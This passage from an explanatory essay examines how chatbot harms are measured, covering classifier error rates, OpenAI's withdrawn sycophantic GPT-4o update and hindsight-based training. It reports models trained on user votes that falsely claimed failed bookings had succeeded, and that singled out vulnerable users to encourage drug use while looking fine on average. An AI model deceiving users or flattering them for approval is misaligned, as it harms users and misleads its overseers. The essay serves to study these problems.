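Only 684 of the 1,683 flags, about 41 per cent, are correct. Counting flags would also give a rate of 0.168 per cent for the problem, more than twice the true rate.

The published 0.076 per cent is the share of conversations that the classifier flagged, so we can also work backwards from it. With a specificity of 99.9 per cent, the classifier would flag about 0.1 per cent of conversations even if none were severe. The real specificity, for the screening and rating together, must therefore have been higher than that. If f is the share flagged, the true share is:

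true share = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With f at 0.076 per cent and sensitivity still at 90 per cent, small changes in specificity make a large difference:

| Assumed specificity | True share of severe conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.029% | 34% |
| 99.98% | 0.062% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.073% | 87% |
| 100% | 0.084% | 100% |

We can't tell which row is closest from Sharma and colleagues' validation. One person labelled 50 English conversations for seven features each, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and a rating within one level 96 per cent of the time. The researchers included extra severe cases because a random sample of 50 would probably have had none. This was a sensible way to test whether the classifier recognises severe cases, but it gives little information about false alarms. Even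 if all 50 conversations had been harmless and the classifier had flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 6 per cent. Among the 110,233 conversations that passed the screening, a rate of 1 per cent would produce about 1,100 false flags, nearly as many as the total number of flags in the study.

Errors of a single level matter too. The classifier rated about 7,200 conversations as having moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and about six in seven of those ratings were moderate. If it had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong. These mistakes would be less alarming than flagging a recipe request, since a moderate case can still do harm.

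Other errors lower the estimates. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, the screening removed about 12 per cent of those that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. That number depends on the same unknown error rates and on whether other chatbots' users and replies resemble Claude's.

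The most useful check would be for people to read a random sample of the flagged conversations, with the users' permission. If they read 400, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 5 percentage points. To find out how many severe cases the classifier missed, they would also have to read many more unflagged conversations, or concentrate on those it almost flagged.

### Emotional conversations

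*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examines how people become emotionally involved with ChatGPT. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations without reading them. Five classifiers tested for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. If one of these detected its theme, up to 20 others tested for details, such as the user expressing affection or the AI using a pet name.

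One study followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who mostly spoke English, and used classifiers to detect signs of emotional use in their conversations. For most classifiers, the majority of these people showed the signs in less than 1 per cent of their conversations. But among the top tenth the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. We would therefore learn very little about the people most likely to be affected from an average over all users. Over the three months of the study, most people's use did not become more emotional, but a small group's did.

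Phang and colleagues can't say why. Someone's conversations may become more emotional because she is growing attached to the AI or because her mother is ill. The 28-day trial with OpenAI described earlier helps somewhat because the researchers had both participants' conversations and their survey answers. People who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional signs in their conversations. Those who used ChatGPT longest also showed more of these signs, socialised less and reported more dependence by the end. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so loneliness could have led to heavy use as well as the other way round.

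The researchers randomly assigned the AI's manner. The AI's messages showed more signs of emotion with an engaging voice than with a neutral one, but the users' messages didn't show the same pattern. If they had labelled only whole conversations, the researchers might have mistaken the AI's warmth for the user's attachment.

Classifiers are also more likely to flag long conversations by mistake. In the trial, Phang and colleagues counted a sign as present if the classifier found it in any message. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages, it will flag about 10 per cent of ten-message conversations and 39 per cent of fifty-message ones, even when none contains the sign. Talkative users would then seem more emotional simply because they send more messages. The researchers ran an additional analysis to adjust for this.

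### When the user sounds happier at the end

Anthropic has also studied how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship. Sharma and colleagues describe this work as mainly about emotional well-being. One way to study such conversations is to compare the tone of a user's first and last messages. If she begins with "I can't stop crying" and ends with "thank you, I feel calmer", the conversation seems to have helped.

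This is some evidence that she felt better, and it doesn't depend on her memory because it comes from what she wrote at the time. But people often start a conversation when they feel worst, and many would be calmer half an hour later whatever they did. They also tend to describe the problem first and say thank you last. Someone the AI upsets may close the window without replying, so her last message in the log is from before she was upset.

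A better mood after a conversation also may not lead to better emotional health later, as Kirk and colleagues found with their warmer AIs. A conversation can also be useful even if it leaves the user in a worse mood. If the chatbot had asked Ruth in March about her April bonus, her last message might have been less cheerful than her first, but she might have been better off.

A change of tone is more informative if a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot. People in both groups will tend to calm down and say thank you, so those effects should roughly cancel out in the comparison. If users of one version more often end up angry or hopeless, the company has a reason to look for the cause. The comparison would still cover only feelings during the conversation, so it would miss differences in how people felt the next morning.

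### What happens after the log ends

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. If Ruth opened a new chat every night to ask whether she had been right to resign, a classifier could not distinguish her chats from those of dozens of people who each asked once. Daniel's conversations would be even harder to recognise, because no single one of them changed his life. A company can connect conversations from the same account, as OpenAI did, but if someone also confides in another company's chatbot, each company has an incomplete record.

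Most of the consequences never appear in any log. The log of Ruth's March conversation doesn't include the eleven weeks' wages she later lost, the fact that she began to sleep well, or what her old friend would have advised. If she came to regret the resignation, she probably wouldn't go back to the old chat to say so. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual distortion are probably too low. That is plausible but not certain, because false alarms would make the counts too high, and the researchers checked these particular classifiers on only a handful of real cases.

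It is also easy to misread why people leave. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83 per cent of conversations ended immediately after the assistant gave a poor reply to the complaint. But people may leave just as suddenly because they got a perfect answer or had a train to catch. If someone never comes back, the log doesn't show whether they solved their problem, lost patience or found a friend to talk to.

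### Linking logs to follow-up surveys

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking users for permission to link their conversations to later survey answers. Phang and colleagues did a limited version of this, comparing classifier results with survey answers for about 400 heavy users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of affection, loneliness or a need for support. To protect privacy, the researchers stored only the labels for each conversation. In the trial of giving up ChatGPT, Zhao and colleagues checked some participants' reported use against their ChatGPT records.

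These comparisons help show whether the labels and reports measure what they are supposed to, but not which conversations people were later glad to have had, because neither survey asked about particular conversations. OpenAI's survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many voice users never saw the survey. Anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT wouldn't have seen it either.

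Suppose a company gets users' permission in advance to follow up on their conversations about personal decisions. Its classifier flags 1 per cent of these conversations as risky. Three months later, the company asks 500 people with flagged conversations and 500 with unflagged ones whether the conversation was good or bad for them, and everyone answers. Thirty per cent of the flagged group say it was bad, compared with 6 per cent of the unflagged group.

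The flags are clearly informative, since people in the flagged group are five times as likely to say the conversation was bad for them. But in every 10,000 conversations, people judge 30 of the 100 flagged ones to be bad, and 594 of the 9,900 unflagged ones. If the company used the flags alone to estimate harm, it would miss about 95 per cent of the conversations that people later considered bad.

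The 30 bad conversations among the unflagged 500 would be especially worth reading, if the users consented. Some may contain sensible-sounding advice that turned out badly through bad luck. Others may share a fault that nobody had thought to look for, such as never asking how much money the person had saved, and the company could add it to the classifier's instructions. The company should also review the conversations of the 70 per cent of the flagged group who didn't call theirs bad. Many of those flags may have been false alarms, but someone who still believes in a conspiracy that the AI confirmed wouldn't call the conversation bad either.

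## Training AI on later judgements instead of immediate ratings

A company that has learned which conversations people later judged bad could also train its next model on those judgements instead of the ratings people gave at the time. Two reasons to try this are the results of training on immediate approval and an experiment in which raters learned how the advice had turned out before they judged it.

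### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its longer account, OpenAI says the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

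OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed the model's memory, and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving more weight to the thumbs signal can push a model towards flattery even if both signals' scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal scores them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has 20 per cent of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it has 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

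Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs votes, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of vote that had helped to train the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up votes will probably earn more of them whether or not it has become more useful.

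OpenAI changed several things at once, so this was not a controlled experiment on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company described its explanation as an early assessment. It was also watching user feedback, among other evidence, over the weekend when it recognised the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

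### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on user votes could change a model. They started with Llama‑3‑8B, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, the simulated users voted thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on those votes before the next round.

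In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a thumbs down if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a developer looking at average behaviour would see very little wrong.

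Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying but more often discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change in the harmful models.

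The researchers decided how the simulated users would vote, so these experiments can't be used to estimate how many real people would reward harmful advice. They do show that a small minority rewarding it could be enough to train a model to give it.

### A forecast that the chatbot can influence

Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. Liang and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which a language model simulates what happens after the conversation and the rater sees this outcome before giving a rating.

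Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the person's state of mind when it ends, including what she believes and what she is likely to do. Let s be the facts, such as whether a television is 8K. EU(s, z) is how well things will go for her, on average, if the facts are s and she acts as someone in state z would. Then:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

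hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is what she believes about the facts after the conversation, and P(s | w) is what the simulator predicts from its own information, w, which the developer chooses to exclude the conversation. Both values depend on z, because what the chatbot said affects what she buys. But in the foresight value, z also affects which facts she expects, so the chatbot can raise this value just by making her more optimistic.

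Suppose a television is not 8K, the shopper needs one that is, and a purchase is worth 1 if it is suitable and −1 if it isn't:

| What the chatbot tells her | Her belief that it is 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 8K | 95% | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1 |
| It is not 8K | 5% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

An immediate rating is close to the foresight value, so training on it favours lying. Training on the hindsight value favours telling the truth if the simulator has the correct specification. The simulator doesn't have to be certain. If it gave the television a 30 per cent chance of being 8K, the purchase would have a hindsight value of −0.4, which is still worse than buying nothing.

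In practice the separation is less complete than in the formula. The rater sees the simulated outcome but also remembers the conversation, so a charming chatbot could still get a better rating than its advice deserves.

### Shopping with and without hindsight

To test the method, Liang and colleagues had a larger model, Llama‑3.1‑70B, play a customer. The customer consulted chatbots in two online shops, decided whether to buy something and then chose the shop with the better service. They collected 10,000 of these choices for training. In the hindsight version, a customer who bought something found out whether it met her requirement before choosing between the shops.

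The researchers then scored purchases on the scale described earlier, from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the customer pays $500 for another suitable one, the purchase scores 400/500, or 0.8.

When a small model, Llama‑2‑7B, was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers rated it highly even though it harmed them on average. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised average utility to 0.18.

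The researchers also tested two versions of Llama‑3‑8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked one of the chatbots about the products' features or prices. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

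| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received similar first ratings, but they differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in both utility and the second rating. These differences are several times larger than most of the later effects in the trials that lasted weeks.

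People who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight higher first ratings tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no clear relationship for the other chatbot. So a rating at the end of a conversation can be good evidence of benefit if the AI has told the truth, but training on those ratings can remove their connection to benefit.

The effect was probably so large because the task suited the method. Each question about a feature had one correct answer, the chatbot knew when the specification was missing, and the customer learned the truth within minutes. Participants chose their questions from a short list and got replies that the researchers had generated in advance. They also shared just ten shopping scenarios, so the 200 participants provide less independent evidence than 200 people with separate scenarios would. The second rating came too soon to be a considered judgement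 of how the purchase had affected anyone's life.

Neither chatbot was trained on data from people. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74 per cent.

### When the outcome is harder to simulate

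A simulator for career advice would have to predict how Ruth's search for work would go, and no product specification contains that information. Liang and colleagues found that their method still worked with a weaker simulator. When Llama‑2‑7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the much larger model. They also argue that errors in a simulator are less dangerous than errors in a person's forecast, because what the chatbot says can't make the simulator's errors worse.

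That is an advantage, but training can still exploit a consistent mistake in the simulator's predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that most people who resign will find better jobs within a month, a chatbot will get higher ratings for advising people to resign, without needing to deceive the simulator. To find such mistakes, a developer would have to compare the simulator's predictions with what happened to real people, separately for different kinds of advice.

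Training with hindsight can fail when the rater never sees the alternatives. In the researchers' example, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained this way says that only a $950 model has them, although a $770 one does too. The customer buys the $950 model, finds that the racks adjust and has no reason to complain, even though her utility is only 770/950, or 0.81. She doesn't know what would have happened with better advice. A version of the method that also tells the rater about the other products can correct this in a shop. For Ruth, it would have to simulate staying in her old job, calling her friend and resigning in April, and each simulation could be wrong.

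**Outcomes that take years.** The simulator can produce five years of consequences in seconds, so nobody has to wait. The question is how much of the future it must cover. In the researchers' model, a person's utility is the sum of how well things go at each step, with later steps counting less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is how well a step goes, and γ is a number below 1. They prove that if the rater sees enough steps, her choices will come close to those of someone who has seen everything. After n steps, the steps still to come have γⁿ of the total weight. If each month counts 10 per cent less than the last, a rater who sees six months misses 53 per cent of the weight, and one who sees five years misses 0.2 per cent. If each month counts 1 per cent less, which is closer to how most people would think about a career, they miss 94 and 55 per cent. The proof therefore gives little reassurance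 about advice with lasting effects unless the simulator is accurate over decades.

Luck distorts ratings less in simulation than in real life, because a developer can simulate the same advice a hundred times and average the ratings. But averaging doesn't correct outcome bias. In the earlier example, 70 people in 100 get a pay rise when they ask for one. If raters give the advice to ask 5 when it works and 1 when it doesn't, the average is 3.8. If they give 4 to advice not to ask, training will make the chatbot discourage anyone whose chance is below 75 per cent, even if a refusal would only embarrass them a little. To avoid this, the developer could show raters the whole range of simulated outcomes at once and have them judge the advice against that.

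By September, Ruth earns 8 per cent less and sleeps properly. Even a perfect simulator couldn't determine whether that is a good result, so the answer depends on who rates it. A hired rater might care most about the pay. Ruth would be a better judge, but in March she hasn't yet lived with the lower pay or the better sleep, and she may value them differently in September. Daniel's case is harder still, because a rater shown an accurate prediction of his contentment with fewer friends would approve of the conversations that changed his mind.

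Developers could avoid simulation by asking real users months later. Users would then be judging real events, but the chatbot would have had months to influence those users. If developers rewarded Ruth's approval in September, they would also reward the nightly reassurance that helped produce it. Williams and colleagues note that some researchers expect manipulation to become a bigger problem when training rewards longer-term results. In their own exploratory tests, training over up to ten steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training and don't take it as a sign of safety.

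### Deciding which reply deserves the credit

Real follow-up judgements also arrive long after the replies they are supposed to train. Daniel's 9 out of 10 in September covers about 240 evenings. If he got ten replies an evening, he gave one rating for 2,400 replies, and nobody can tell from it that the question helped him and the praise didn't. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

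*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that carry out long tasks with software. Its method looks back over a whole failed attempt, picks out the actions that seem to have caused the failure, and trains the model with feedback on only those actions. In two tests, it scored up to 13.6 percentage points higher on average than a method that gave feedback on every turn. However, a program can check whether such a task succeeded, and it is harder to check whether a conversation in February led Daniel to lose a friend.

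Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that it is hard to attribute a later change in a person's life to particular behaviour by a model, because family, work and much else also affect users. Studies that follow people for months are expensive to scale up, and their results usually appear after developers have finished training the model.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should still offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. They would keep ordinary ratings for tasks such as coding and summarising. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. Telling her that the other person is probably just busy may be a reasonable reply once. After several weeks it may keep her from facing the situation,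 though no rating of a single reply would penalise it. They describe three signals that a developer could use instead:

| Signal | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of each reply | Score whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, consider another person's view, or feel supported without the AI endorsing her account | Someone must show that these features lead to better outcomes |
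| A predicted outcome | Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and reward replies that improve the prediction | Someone must still choose which outcome to predict |
| Comparisons of whole conversations | Prefer conversations that people later regret less | Developers must collect later judgements, which is slow and expensive |

Updating the predicted outcome after each reply makes it possible to score individual replies by their effect on a distant result. Suppose a model predicts a 50 per cent chance that Ruth will be glad of the conversation in six months. The prediction rises to 65 per cent after the chatbot asks about her savings, then falls to 60 per cent after the chatbot drafts the letter. The two replies score +15 and −5 points, which add up to the overall change of +10. Because the points always add up to the overall change, the chatbot can't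 gain more by repeatedly lowering and raising the prediction.

However, the prediction is based on the text of the conversation, so if calm, thoughtful users tend to have better outcomes, a chatbot could score higher by making a conversation sound calm and thoughtful. Hindsight simulation avoids this weakness by keeping the conversation out of the simulator. The predictor may also give advice a higher score because the problem was easy, since people who ask about a small disagreement will usually be happier six months later than people who ask about a divorce.

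Using later judgements to choose between finished models would be simpler than training on them. A company could randomly assign users to two versions, survey them a month later as described earlier, and release the version that did better, without needing to know which reply had helped. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest that developers first use follow-ups for evaluation, and train on them only after showing that the measures are valid. The company would still have to watch for the second problem in OpenAI's release, because a measure becomes less trustworthy as a check once developers have trained on it.

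Another objection is that an AI trained for users' long-term good will lecture them or override what they want. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the AI carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The AI would have to explain its disagreements briefly, and the user could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that labels and default settings could still steer people. The users who would gain most from being challenged may also leave that mode off, since more than half of the people Ibrahim and colleagues asked to pick an AI chose the sycophantic one.

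A developer could seek the same behaviour by changing a model's instructions, which is faster than retraining it. On a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI gave its model new instructions that reduced much of the harm within hours, but it still withdrew the model. Anderson and colleagues think that if a model has learned to seek immediate approval, instructions will keep conflicting with its training.

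### What developers say they aim for

In its first account of the failed update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The list of planned changes in its fuller account three days later doesn't mention this. OpenAI returned to the aim in August. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness in the real world, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment."

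OpenAI says in the post that it cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they have done what they came to do, and that less time is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also announces reminders to take a break during long sessions, and says that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a partner instead of telling them what to do. By that standard, the chatbot that drafted Ruth's resignation letter in March should have asked her some questions first.

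OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Ruth's visits during her eleven weeks out of work would have counted as a success by this measure, whether or not the reassurance helped her. The company expects people who benefit to subscribe for the long term, so it has a financial reason to help them, although it would earn the same from someone who subscribed out of habit.

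Social media and video platforms have already made a similar change. Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, describe how companies that recommend content moved from counting clicks to estimating long-term value. The companies mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the product, which can worsen problems such as addiction. Denton and colleagues warn developers of generative AI not to do the same.

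Written principles are another way to depend less on ratings. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges replies by written rules, and developers train on its judgements. A rule against flattery can apply even when users enjoy being flattered. But Denton and colleagues point out that such methods still generally assess separate replies, not the effects of months of use. OpenAI wrote in its August post that more than 90 physicians helped write standards for judging long and complex conversations. An expert can use these standards to recognise a poor reply to someone in distress, but not to find out how that person was a month later.

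The August post contains no results for long-term usefulness and doesn't explain how OpenAI measures it, so readers can't tell from the post whether the company is meeting its aim. OpenAI has taken part in research that followed users over time, including the 28-day trial described earlier, but that trial didn't test whether each new version of ChatGPT helped people more than the last.

Anderson and colleagues want any company that advertises a well-being mode to say what it has trained the mode to do, and to repeat the same tests after each major update. To report on long-term usefulness, a company could publish how many users it invited to a follow-up survey, how many replied, and how their answers differed between the old and new versions. It could do this without releasing anyone's conversations.
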